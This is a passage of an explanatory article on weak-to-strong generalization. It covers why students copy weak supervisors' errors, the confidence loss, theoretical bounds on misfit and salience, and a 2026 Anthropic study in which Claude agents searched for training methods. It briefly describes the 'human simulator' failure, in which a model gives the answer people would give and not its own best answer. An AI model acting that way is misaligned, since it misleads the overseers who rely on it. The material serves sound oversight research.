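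## Imitation of the supervisor's errors

Reward modeling students may have recovered so little because they learned to reproduce their supervisors' mistakes. Naive finetuning encourages this on every task, so it could explain the low recovery in reward modeling only if copying mistakes hurt students more there than on the language tasks.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A model usually overfits by memorizing particular training examples, often after repeated training on them. The reward modeling students were trained on each comparison only once, but their accuracy often peaked and then dropped during training when they were much larger than their supervisors.

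Burns and colleagues attribute the drop to a different kind of overfitting, in which the student learns the pattern behind the supervisor's errors. The student can then keep getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels, even on new examples, while getting worse at the task. EleutherAI describes this in terms of prior belief and evidence. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough rules than for the intended task, but pretraining gives the student a higher prior on the intended task.

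The film review example shows how this could produce a rise and then a fall. Suppose pretraining favors "Is the review positive?" over "Would the small model call it positive?" by 1,000 to 1. Both rules fit the labels on ordinary reviews equally well, but each sarcastic review that the supervisor mislabels fits the second rule better, say by a factor of two. Ten such reviews favor the second rule by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which roughly cancels the initial odds. If one review in 50 is mislabeled this way, the two rules are about level after 500 reviews. Until then, the labels mostly help the student settle on the task. After that, they increasingly favor copying the supervisor. A neural network doesn't keep explicit odds like these, but the example shows why more data can hurt even if no review appears twice.

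Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive part of this curve for a much simpler student. The student is a single vector of weights w, which training with the squared loss moves toward the supervisor's labels, and v is the vector that solves the task. If w is already fairly close to v, the average training gradient g satisfies

g · (w − v) ≥ μd² − φd

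Here d is the distance between w and v, μ is the strength of the pull toward the correct solution, and φ is an upper bound on the supervisor's bias. A small training step brings the student closer to v when the left side is positive, which the inequality guarantees as long as d is greater than φ/μ. A student that starts farther away than this therefore improves at first, but the guarantee no longer holds once d falls to φ/μ, which happens sooner with a more biased supervisor.

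Yao and colleagues conclude that performance improves early and then levels off. They also prove that a student without pretraining would start too far from v to learn anything useful on the hard tasks they model. Their analysis accounts for the early improvement in the reward modeling data and the limit on it, but not for the decline that follows.

### How often student and supervisor agree

A more direct way to look for copying is to count how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer on the test. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three types of task and at all model sizes, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, a student that answered every question correctly would agree with it on exactly 70%. Any higher agreement means the two share some mistakes.

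The student and supervisor may make the same mistakes because both fail on the same hard questions, even when the student hasn't copied the supervisor. The strong ceiling model never sees the supervisor's labels, so its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes would be a useful baseline.

In reward modeling, high agreement with the supervisor is even weaker evidence of imitation, because a model's "mistake" is only a disagreement with a human labeler. If labelers pick the better reply about 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a supervisor that matches 63% of their choices would pick the better reply in about 69% of pairs. A student that always picked the better reply would then agree with the supervisor on about 69% of pairs, six points more than the supervisor's measured accuracy, without copying it.

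Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the weak labels, including the mistakes. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least when finetuning data is limited. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs, had found something similar.

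Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though overfitting was worst where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. Both can be true because overfitting is a drop from a student's own peak. For example, a large student's accuracy might peak at 76% and finish at 72%, while a small student's climbs to 66% and stays there. The large student has lost four points to overfitting, but it has still copied fewer mistakes overall than the small one.

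Agreement fell with student size on all three tasks, although PGR rose with student size only on the language tasks. A student that copies less doesn't necessarily recover more, because it also has to be right when it disagrees. On a yes-or-no task,

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = D × (2c − 1)

where D is the share of questions on which the two disagree, and c is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If they disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right in 60% of those cases, it gains 4 points. If it is right in only 52% of them, it gains 0.8 points.

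A small gain in reward modeling could therefore mean either that students imitated their supervisors, rarely disagreeing with them, or that they disagreed fairly often and were wrong almost as often as they were right. For instance, a student that gained 0.7 points while disagreeing on 10% of pairs would have been right in just 53.5% of the disagreements. Noise in the human labels also pushes this share toward one half.

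### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested how much the type of error matters when the number of errors stays the same. They first built a case in which the student could copy its supervisor exactly. They trained linear classifiers on some of the internal features that a medium-sized model computes for each SciQ science question. A classifier with more features can reproduce any classifier with fewer by giving the extra features zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

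The students barely improved on these supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became substantially more accurate than the labels in it.

Random errors do little harm because they don't form a pattern. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, which is still above one half. But if a supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the best-fitting prediction for those reviews is the wrong answer. In a third version, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise was added, because it filtered out the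 noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

They repeated the comparison with finetuned language models on several datasets. One set of labels came from a real weak supervisor. For the others, they started from correct labels and flipped the same number, choosing

- examples at random,
- the longest examples,
- the shortest examples,
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or
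- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct.

Recovery varied widely between these sets of labels, although all had the same accuracy. With the real supervisor's labels, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. They learned errors much faster when the errors were on the longest examples. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

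The length result may be relevant to reward modeling because, if a small reward model overrates long replies, its errors follow a rule that a student can learn quickly. Burns and colleagues ran these experiments only on language datasets, so the results are not evidence that this happened with the ChatGPT data. Someone with access to that data could check whether student and supervisor share more mistakes on pairs where one reply is much longer.

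In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak label as an opinion and asked the model what it thought. The average PGR with naive finetuning fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002 ± 0.003. The supervisor was no less accurate than before, so making its answers easy to copy was enough to remove almost all of the recovery.

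### Why future models may copy more easily

Burns and colleagues worry that supervising superhuman models will resemble this extreme case more than their main experiment, because future models will have had so much practice at predicting people. A model that fails this way gives the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer, and researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge call it a "human simulator". The largest students in the 2023 experiment were the worst at copying their supervisors, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be.

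How much easier is unknown. Burns and colleagues suggest having people, such as third-grade children, supervise the models in some experiments and checking whether the results look similar. They still say in OpenAI's announcement of the work that the setup captures some of the key difficulties, and they list fixing its differences from the real problem as future work.

The reward modeling test treats human choices as correct, so a student that copies the labelers' mistakes scores higher. But a superhuman model supervised by people needs to avoid human mistakes, and even a PGR of 1 on this data would not show that a model can avoid them.

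### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues gave the student's own answers some weight in training. They replaced the ordinary loss with

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for labels that are probabilities. For a given question, f is the student's predicted probability that the answer is yes, and w is the supervisor's. A second label, s, is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if f is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much s counts.

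Training on this loss is the same as training on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αs. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of w = 0.3 and the student gives 0.8, which rounds to s = 1. Naive finetuning uses 0.3 as the label and pushes the student to change its answer. The blended label is 0.65 when α is 0.5 and 0.825 when α is 0.75. Both are above 0.5, so the student can keep its answer.

The weight α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore first learns what the task is from the weak labels, and its own answers count for more later. Once α is above 0.5, the blended label is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, whatever the supervisor predicted. For the largest students, the weak labels therefore probably have most of their influence early in training. If the student's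 answers are wrong at that point, the loss reinforces those errors too.

Burns and colleagues set the threshold t for each batch at the median of the student's predictions, so that exactly half of them round to 1. This suits the language datasets, which contain about as many right answers as wrong ones, and it prevents the student from reinforcing the same answer for every example. The balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but helped considerably in a few cases. It is practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers, so it can't be used for choosing chess moves.

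On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets, it recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive finetuning. It also helped little or hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

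The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions that the supervisor had answered wrongly, as Burns and colleagues intended. In a few of the most successful cases, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisors. The loss also reduced overfitting. At wide gaps between supervisor and student, using correct labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

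Standard remedies for overfitting did much less. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, restricting how much finetuning could change the model, and using a loss designed for noisy labels. None of these helped significantly. They also tried keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels, which helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but not when 70% to 80% were.

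Burns and colleagues report results for the confidence loss on language tasks, but not for reward modeling. Their best method for reward modeling was extra training on the text of the conversations. The confidence loss would be easy to apply there, because choosing between two replies is also a yes-or-no question, and randomizing the order of the replies would keep the two answers balanced. Le and colleagues later used the loss on public preference data.

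### EleutherAI's retest

EleutherAI tried the confidence loss with the same supervisor (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and student (Llama 3 8B) as before. It set α to 0.5 and the threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 language datasets.

EleutherAI still calls the evidence weak. Its paired t-test of whether the average improvement across datasets was above zero gave a p-value of 0.135, meaning that if the loss had no average effect, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 13.5% of the time. A second test, which ranks the differences by size, gave a p-value of 0.079. The count of 16 out of 21 looks more convincing by itself, since a fair coin flipped 21 times would land heads at least 16 times only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of each difference, so the declines on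 the other five datasets must have been fairly large compared with the gains.

This result is consistent with the jump to nearly 80%, which Burns and colleagues saw with a far larger student. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's charts, and found that the confidence loss made little difference at those points in OpenAI's results either. It assumed that GPT-4 has around two trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size, which would put Llama 3 8B at less than a fifty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

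EleutherAI tested several other ways of relying more on what the student already knew. In one, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model then learned from the new labels. Even if that copy imitated its labels perfectly, it would do about as well as the first student, so the method seemed unlikely to hurt performance. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. One explanation EleutherAI offers is that ordinary finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, imitating the supervisor's errors would do little harm at this scale.

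### When disagreement guarantees improvement

In one mathematical setting, a student that disagrees with its supervisor is certain to be better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the remaining difference between the trained student and the weak labels the misfit. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

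All three quantities are average squared differences between predictions. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof treats each model's predictions on all possible inputs as a single point, so that the average squared difference between two models is the squared distance between their points. The functions that the student could learn make up a region, and training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the region, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. At a smaller angle, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly toward the truth, so it would not be at the closest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at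 least the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the squared distance from the student to the supervisor.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, with the squared loss.
- The region is convex, so any blend of two functions in it is also in it. Finetuning only a model's last linear layer meets this condition.
- The strong model can represent the true answer exactly.
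- Training finds the exact minimum.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions by adding error terms, which shrink as the strong model's best possible fit improves and as the number of weak labels grows. In experiments with artificial data, molecular properties and student essay scores, the improvement largely tracked the misfit. The error terms can still matter, though. For one supervisor on one molecule dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which can't be the strong model's error because a squared error is never negative.

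If the student can represent the supervisor exactly, the closest point in the region is the supervisor itself, so the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Burns and colleagues created much the same situation by giving the student every feature the supervisor used, and found little improvement.

Language tasks and reward modeling use cross-entropy, which the 2024 theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another and satisfies a similar version of Pythagoras' theorem.

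KL divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first, and the proof needs the opposite order from ordinary finetuning, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the naively finetuned students of 2023. Ordinary linear classifiers also don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju have the student learn a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. Even then, the theorem guarantees a lower loss on the true task but not higher accuracy.

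Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method on four language datasets, with the original GPT-2 as supervisor, larger versions of it as students, and k set to 100. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and the larger students disagreed with it more and did better. But the improvement was smaller than the misfit, while under the theorem it should be at least as large, apart from the error term. They attributed this largely to a failure of the assumption that the strong model can represent the true answer exactly, because their strong models had a substantial loss even after training on correct labels. When they used the best strong model's predictions in place of the true answers, misfit and improvement matched more closely.

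OpenAI's released code includes a fifth dataset, of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left it out because OpenAI's own results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to beat random guessing, so their experiments can't show whether disagreement is a sign of improvement in reward modeling. In the theory, the answer depends on whether the strong model can represent what people prefer.

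### How much imitation explains

Overfitting during training explains only a small part of the shortfall in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best point typically added only about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling, compared with about 15 on the language tasks. Overfitting therefore lowered PGR more on the language tasks, yet students still recovered more of the gap on them. Reward modeling students close in size to their supervisors also recovered little, even though their performance typically didn't decline at all during training.

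However, early stopping can't undo copying that happens from the start, so imitation as a whole may lower the result by more than 5 points. The language results suggest the difference can be large. At wide gaps, perfect early stopping would have brought naive finetuning to roughly 40%, while the confidence loss reached nearly 80% at the widest gap.

The confidence loss would help reward modeling this much only if the students' judgments were clearly better than their supervisors'. If students were right in barely half of their disagreements with supervisors, reinforcing their answers would gain little. OpenAI could check this with its existing models and data by reporting how often the reward modeling students disagreed with their supervisors and how often the students were right in those cases.

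## Whether the strong model already represents the task

Ignoring a supervisor's mistakes helps a student only if its own predictions are better. The optimistic argument is that weak labels only have to elicit an ability the student already has, but this may be truer of some tasks than others. A large model has been trained on many film reviews and probably already represents whether a review is positive. It may represent less clearly which reply these contractors would choose. If so, weak labels in reward modeling had less existing ability to elicit, and recovery would be low even for students that copied few mistakes.

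Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if it is readily available in a model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes between its input and output. They have no exact definition and leave one to future work, so their evidence is indirect. On language tasks, they looked at how little it takes to get right answers out of a large model. In reward modeling, they tried to make the concept more salient and checked whether recovery improved.

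### How little it takes to get the answers

The simplest method is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Burns and colleagues wrote a short instruction for each of seven language datasets, including SciQ and three of the four ETHICS datasets. The SciQ instruction was to respond with 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instruction, and the five-shot prompt added five labeled examples.

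Most models did poorly with either prompt. But on many of the tasks, the largest models did almost as well with five correctly labeled examples as with full finetuning. Five science questions can't teach a model much science, so these models must already have had most of the knowledge.

The researchers then labeled the five examples with the weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but the largest students still roughly matched or beat the same models naively finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat both. For these students, naive finetuning on a whole training set of weak labels helped little more than five weak labels did, as one would expect if the labels mainly identify the task.

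There is no such result for reward modeling, where it would be especially useful. The strong ceiling should measure what the model already represents, but training on human comparisons can also teach it new things, such as these labelers' dislike of long apologies. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 63%, the strong model could score 66% using only what it represented before training on the comparisons, and the ceiling is 70%. Weak labels that drew out all of that prior information and added nothing would give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 3/7, or about 0.43. OpenAI could estimate how much of the ceiling performance was available before that training by prompting its largest models to pick the better reply.

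Linear probes examine the representations more directly. Researchers freeze the model, record the activations in its final layer, and train a classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of them. The classifier can compute little by itself, so high accuracy means the model's activations already encoded the answer in an easily readable form.

On a subset of the language datasets, probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for models finetuned on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also finetuned models on weak labels, then trained probes on those models with correct labels. These probes reached 78%, closing 6 points of the 10-point gap, and were noticeably more accurate than the weakly finetuned models' own answers. Finetuning on weak labels had therefore made the right concept easier for a probe to extract.

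This isn't yet a usable method, because the last step needs correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more salient, then using a simpler probe-based method to look for it without correct labels.

The 2023 paper has no probe results for the ChatGPT data, but Yao and colleagues later probed open models on two public preference datasets, one covering helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They took 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during pretraining, from a Pythia model and 317 from an OLMo model, each with about 7 billion parameters. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. Students built on the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Those built on later checkpoints beat it, and their accuracy then leveled off.

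Over the first 50 checkpoints, students did better where a probe could read the preferences more accurately. For Pythia, probe accuracy accounted for 66% of the variance in student accuracy on the helpfulness data and 90% on the harmlessness data. For OLMo, it accounted for 44% and 56%. Yao and colleagues conclude that weak supervision starts to work once the concept is readable enough.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many abilities improve together early in pretraining. On OLMo's helpfulness data, the ordinary evaluation loss explained 45% of the variance in student accuracy, and the probe explained 44%. Also, the students were linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so they were much like probes trained on weak labels. The results show that models of this size represent preferences to some extent, but not whether preferences are less available than sentiment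 or entailment, because the experiments didn't test those tasks.

### Training on the conversations without the preferences

Burns and colleagues tested salience in reward modeling mainly through generative finetuning. Before training the student on any labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT comparison data, as in pretraining. This text contained every conversation with all its candidate replies, even those labelers had ranked worst, but did not show which replies they preferred.

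They had reason to expect this to work. In earlier research, a language model finetuned only to predict the text of online reviews had developed a clear internal representation of sentiment. Developers also commonly build reward models from models already finetuned on examples of good behavior.

The extra step made both the students and the models trained on correct labels more accurate, so a fair comparison needs a new ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 63%, and the step brings the student to 65% and raises the ceiling from 70% to 71%. PGR is 2/8, or 0.25, against the new ceiling, but 2/7, or about 0.29, against the old one. Burns and colleagues used the new ceiling, and PGR still rose by about 10–20 percentage points. Added to the usual 10%, this gives roughly 20–30%.

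Adding early stopping with the correct labels gave the 30–40% figure, which "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess. That comparison favors reward modeling, because the language tasks did far better at wide gaps between the weak and strong models when trained with their own best method, the confidence loss. A developer without correct labels should expect something closer to 20–30%.

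In the main experiment, only the student got the extra step, so it might have improved simply because it had more training on this kind of conversation than the supervisor. To check this, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisors the step too, and PGR still improved.

A more serious doubt is that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. By learning to predict them, the student might pick up what an expert's answer to a medical question looks like, which its supervisor could not have shown it. Even without the preference labels, the student would still be training on work better than its supervisor's. Developers of a superhuman model would have no replies from anything more capable than that model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

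Even without a leak, the gain might not come from salience, because generative finetuning also familiarizes the student with the format of the conversations and the kinds of request in them. The researchers didn't report probing the models before and after finetuning to see whether preferences had become easier to read. They also didn't report trying generative finetuning on language tasks. If it raised PGR just as much there, it would be a good general technique but would do little to explain why reward modeling started so low.

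Still, this is the best evidence for salience as a cause. A step that gave the strong model no information about preferences increased the recovery at least twofold, so training on weak labels alone had clearly failed to draw out a good deal of the model's usable ability.

### What the pretraining data gave away

Weak-to-strong generalization may have worked well on the language tasks partly because the models had already seen very similar material in pretraining, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ in some form, for instance on online forums.

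Leakage probably helped the language tasks most. Online reviews often come with a star rating, and forum threads often contain a question, several answers and a comment saying which one is right. The chess games in the pretraining data helped less directly with puzzles. Trained contractors' comparisons of two chatbot replies must have been much rarer, which would fit the low recovery in reward modeling. But nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation, and the 2023 paper doesn't measure how often the models had met each task.

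Pretraining leakage raises the ceiling as well as the student's score, so it doesn't automatically raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). It helps the student more than the ceiling model if familiarity with a task makes up for bad labels. For example, a student that saw thousands of rated reviews in pretraining needs the weak labels only to indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, whereas the ceiling model could learn the task from its correct labels without having seen those reviews.

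Burns and colleagues' image classification experiment avoids this leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet. The students were built on vision models trained with DINO, a method that uses pictures without labels. The researchers froze these models and trained only a linear classifier on top.

DINO was trained without category labels, yet the two students recovered about 58% and 42% of the gap. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model acquired without direct examples of the task, so the lack of such examples doesn't by itself explain a recovery of 10%.

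Image categories may be an unusually easy case, though. A model that learns which pictures look alike will already separate many cats from cars, so training on labels mainly teaches it the groups' names. Two fluent replies to the same question may differ in much less obvious ways. Freezing the DINO models also limited how closely the students could fit AlexNet's mistakes, which may have improved recovery independently of salience.

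### What theory assumes about pretraining

Recent proofs make the idea of latent knowledge more precise, but they don't predict which of the three tasks should recover least.

In the model that Yao and colleagues analyze, inputs vary in every direction but most strongly along one, u. Pretraining consists of finding u with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. The correct answer depends on the input's component along another direction, v, through a nonlinear function that is hard to learn from scratch. How well pretraining prepares the student depends on the overlap

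ρ = |u · v|

where u and v both have length 1. If ρ is 1, pretraining has found exactly the direction the task needs. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, and in n dimensions its typical overlap with v is about 1/√n. With 10,000 dimensions, that is only 0.01.

The theorem says that the student will stay close to v, with high probability, if

- the variation along u is strong enough to detect,
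- ρ is above a threshold,
- the supervisor's bias is small enough, and
- the training steps are small enough.

The threshold can be very strict. For three example functions, the guarantee covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v, depending on the function, which is an overlap of more than 0.99. In simulations, students could start much farther away, and Yao and colleagues put the region that works in practice at up to about 50 degrees, an overlap of roughly 0.64.

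The overlap ρ is a reasonable stand-in for salience, and it could well be lower for preferences than for sentiment. In the theorem, however, ρ acts only as a threshold. Above that threshold, the error bound depends on the supervisor's bias and the step size, not on ρ. This fits poorly with the reward modeling results, where students nearly always improved, but rarely by much. The simulations fit better, because the student's error after a short training run fell smoothly as ρ rose. Using this relationship to make predictions would require estimating ρ for real tasks.

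Weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining in some mathematical settings. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a student that starts with random weights and learns from a simpler, linear supervisor. The student's advantage comes from its architecture rather than prior learning. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that pretraining is the central mechanism in language models.

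Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward models specifically. They write the true reward as a sum of K parts:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Here x is a prompt together with a reply, and each part depends on one direction, θ. One part might reflect accuracy, for example, and another politeness. For each direction, pretraining has given the strong model a subspace with s dimensions that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The weak supervisor is a small network that has learned just one of the parts.

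Awano and Suzuki prove that training on the supervisor's outputs aligns a fixed share of the student's relevant neurons with the right direction. The number of examples this takes grows roughly as s^(3/2), however many dimensions x has. Training on weak labels can therefore be an efficient way to find something the model already partly represents.

But the proof doesn't allow the student's alignment error to fall below the supervisor's errors. The student surpasses its supervisor by learning the supervisor's part while keeping the other parts, which the supervisor never had. PGR instead measures how much better the student becomes at the task it was taught. The proof also assumes that the student generates its own inputs and that a nonlinear function transforms the supervisor's scores before training. Neither was true of the 2023 experiment. Awano and Suzuki tested the result only on artificial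 data.

Their theory suggests how generative finetuning might work. Training on text from the task could concentrate the student's inputs in the right subspace, which improves the accuracy the proof allows. But it could also pull neurons that serve other parts of the reward toward the same subspace, damaging abilities the student should keep.

A measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer to something that researchers could compare across tasks. Let y stand for the correct labels, and let P_w and P_s be operations that keep roughly what the weak and strong models can learn from their main representations. The weak model's error is then about y − P_w y, and the part that the strong model absorbs is

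P_s(y − P_w y)

Supervisor errors that the strong model can't express don't harm it. Richer representations can therefore hurt as well as help, because they can let the strong model absorb more of the error. Since the measure of this error depends on the task's labels, y, researchers could calculate it for sentiment, entailment and preferences with the same two models. A larger value for preferences would help to explain the low recovery, and would link it to imitation of the supervisor's errors as much as to missing knowledge.

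### Preferences as a bundle of criteria

Perhaps the strong model represents every relevant concept and reward modeling is hard for another reason. A labeler who compares two replies may consider accuracy, clarity, tone, length and safety together. The strong model might represent each of these well but not how much each one counts toward the labeler's choice.

An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose labelers give accuracy a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. The small supervisor often can't tell which reply is more accurate, so its choices look as if accuracy had a weight of only 0.5. Reply A is one point more accurate than reply B but one point less clear. The labelers score A higher by 2 − 1 = 1 point, so they choose A. With the supervisor's weights, the difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a student that fits these weights chooses B, even if it can judge both accuracy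 and clarity perfectly.

The same weakness does no harm on a task with a single criterion. If only accuracy counts, any positive weight on it ranks the more accurate reply first, so weak labels only have to show that more accuracy is better. On a task with several criteria, they also have to show how much each one counts relative to the others.

Preference datasets seem to differ in how they combine criteria. Le and colleagues train a separate supervisor, student and ceiling model for each public dataset, and they report opposite length patterns for helpfulness and responsible behavior. The ChatGPT data were a mixture of several datasets. A student trained on such a mixture would have to find one weighting of the criteria that suits all of them, or infer from each conversation which weighting applies.

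Other evidence suggests that a bundle can still act like a single concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another, on the theory that such labels probably all reflect one concept the model has. The researchers used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant performed comparably to one trained with human supervision.

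A search without human labels shouldn't get this far if preferences were just an arbitrary mix of weights, so by 2025, at least, a strong model apparently had a fairly coherent representation of a good reply. This doesn't show whether the 2023 models had one. Newer pretraining data may contain many more chatbot replies and people's opinions of them, which would be another form of leakage. The evaluation also relied on a different reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus. The 2023 test measured how well a reward model predicted the individual choices of a particular group of labelers, and an assistant can score well on the newer evaluation without its reward model doing that.

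The later comparison by Wen, Qiu and colleagues also counts against bundling as the main cause. Mathematical correctness is a single criterion, yet most existing methods recovered about as little on mathematics as on chat preferences. Bundling might still lower recovery on preferences while something else lowers it on mathematics.

Researchers could test the bundling explanation by having people compare the same pairs of replies twice, once for accuracy alone and once for overall quality. With the same models and training settings, a much higher PGR on accuracy would support the explanation. If PGR stayed low on both, the problem with weak labels would be more basic than how they weigh different qualities.

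Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling recovered less than language tasks, and no later study seems to have isolated the cause. Work since 2023 has mostly looked for methods that raise recovery, or has studied preferences without a language task for comparison. To separate salience from the other explanations, researchers would need to probe and prompt the same large model on both kinds of task before training it on weak labels, then check whether these measurements predict recovery on tasks with similar gaps between supervisor and ceiling.

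## The 2026 automated search that reached near-full recovery on chat preferences

Wen and colleagues tried existing weak-to-strong methods on chat preferences, mathematics and coding, and most recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap. They then had a team of AI agents search for better training methods. In April 2026 they reported that the agents had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The study came from Anthropic and its Fellows program for safety researchers.

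### Models and data

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Both are openly available. The researchers wanted a substantial gap between the two models, a supervisor that did better than guessing, and models small enough for quick experiments. Each finetuning run took less than two hours.

This pair differs from the 2023 pairs in more than size. The student belongs to a newer generation of models than its supervisor. The supervisor had already been trained as a chat assistant, so it may have learned something about people's preferences before it saw any of the study's data.

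In the chat task, a model decides which of two replies is better. In the math task, it decides whether a solution is correct, and in the coding task, whether a program solves the problem. Each task has separate training data for the supervisor and the student, and two test sets. The in-distribution test set uses the same sources as the training data, while the out-of-distribution test set uses different sources or harder problems.

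| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are public collections of human judgments about chatbot replies, while RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are benchmarks for reward models. A student model that had learned only the HelpSteer labelers' habits should do worse on the benchmarks, because different people built them using different methods.

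### The search

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods. They finetuned the student on all the weak labels, and separately on only those the supervisor was confident about. They also tried an unsupervised method that starts from the student's own answers, and trained the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

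The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own isolated sandbox, where it could train models, analyze data and write code. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. The researchers removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent could send the student's predictions any number of times to a remote server, which compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR.

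The nine agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers still made one useful contribution during the search by giving each agent a different starting direction that was short and deliberately vague. One was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (quoted by Clark in *Import AI 454*). A second team of nine agents, with no assigned directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that this team's result was almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. With only one team in each condition, some of the difference between the teams could be luck.

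The comparison with the human researchers is loose. The humans had a week and worked on four existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. A larger human effort might have come closer to 0.97. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the study among those that score agents automatically on a fixed measure, and call its human comparison "bounded".

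### How the two best documented methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93, so the 0.97 must come from another method or another version of one of these five.

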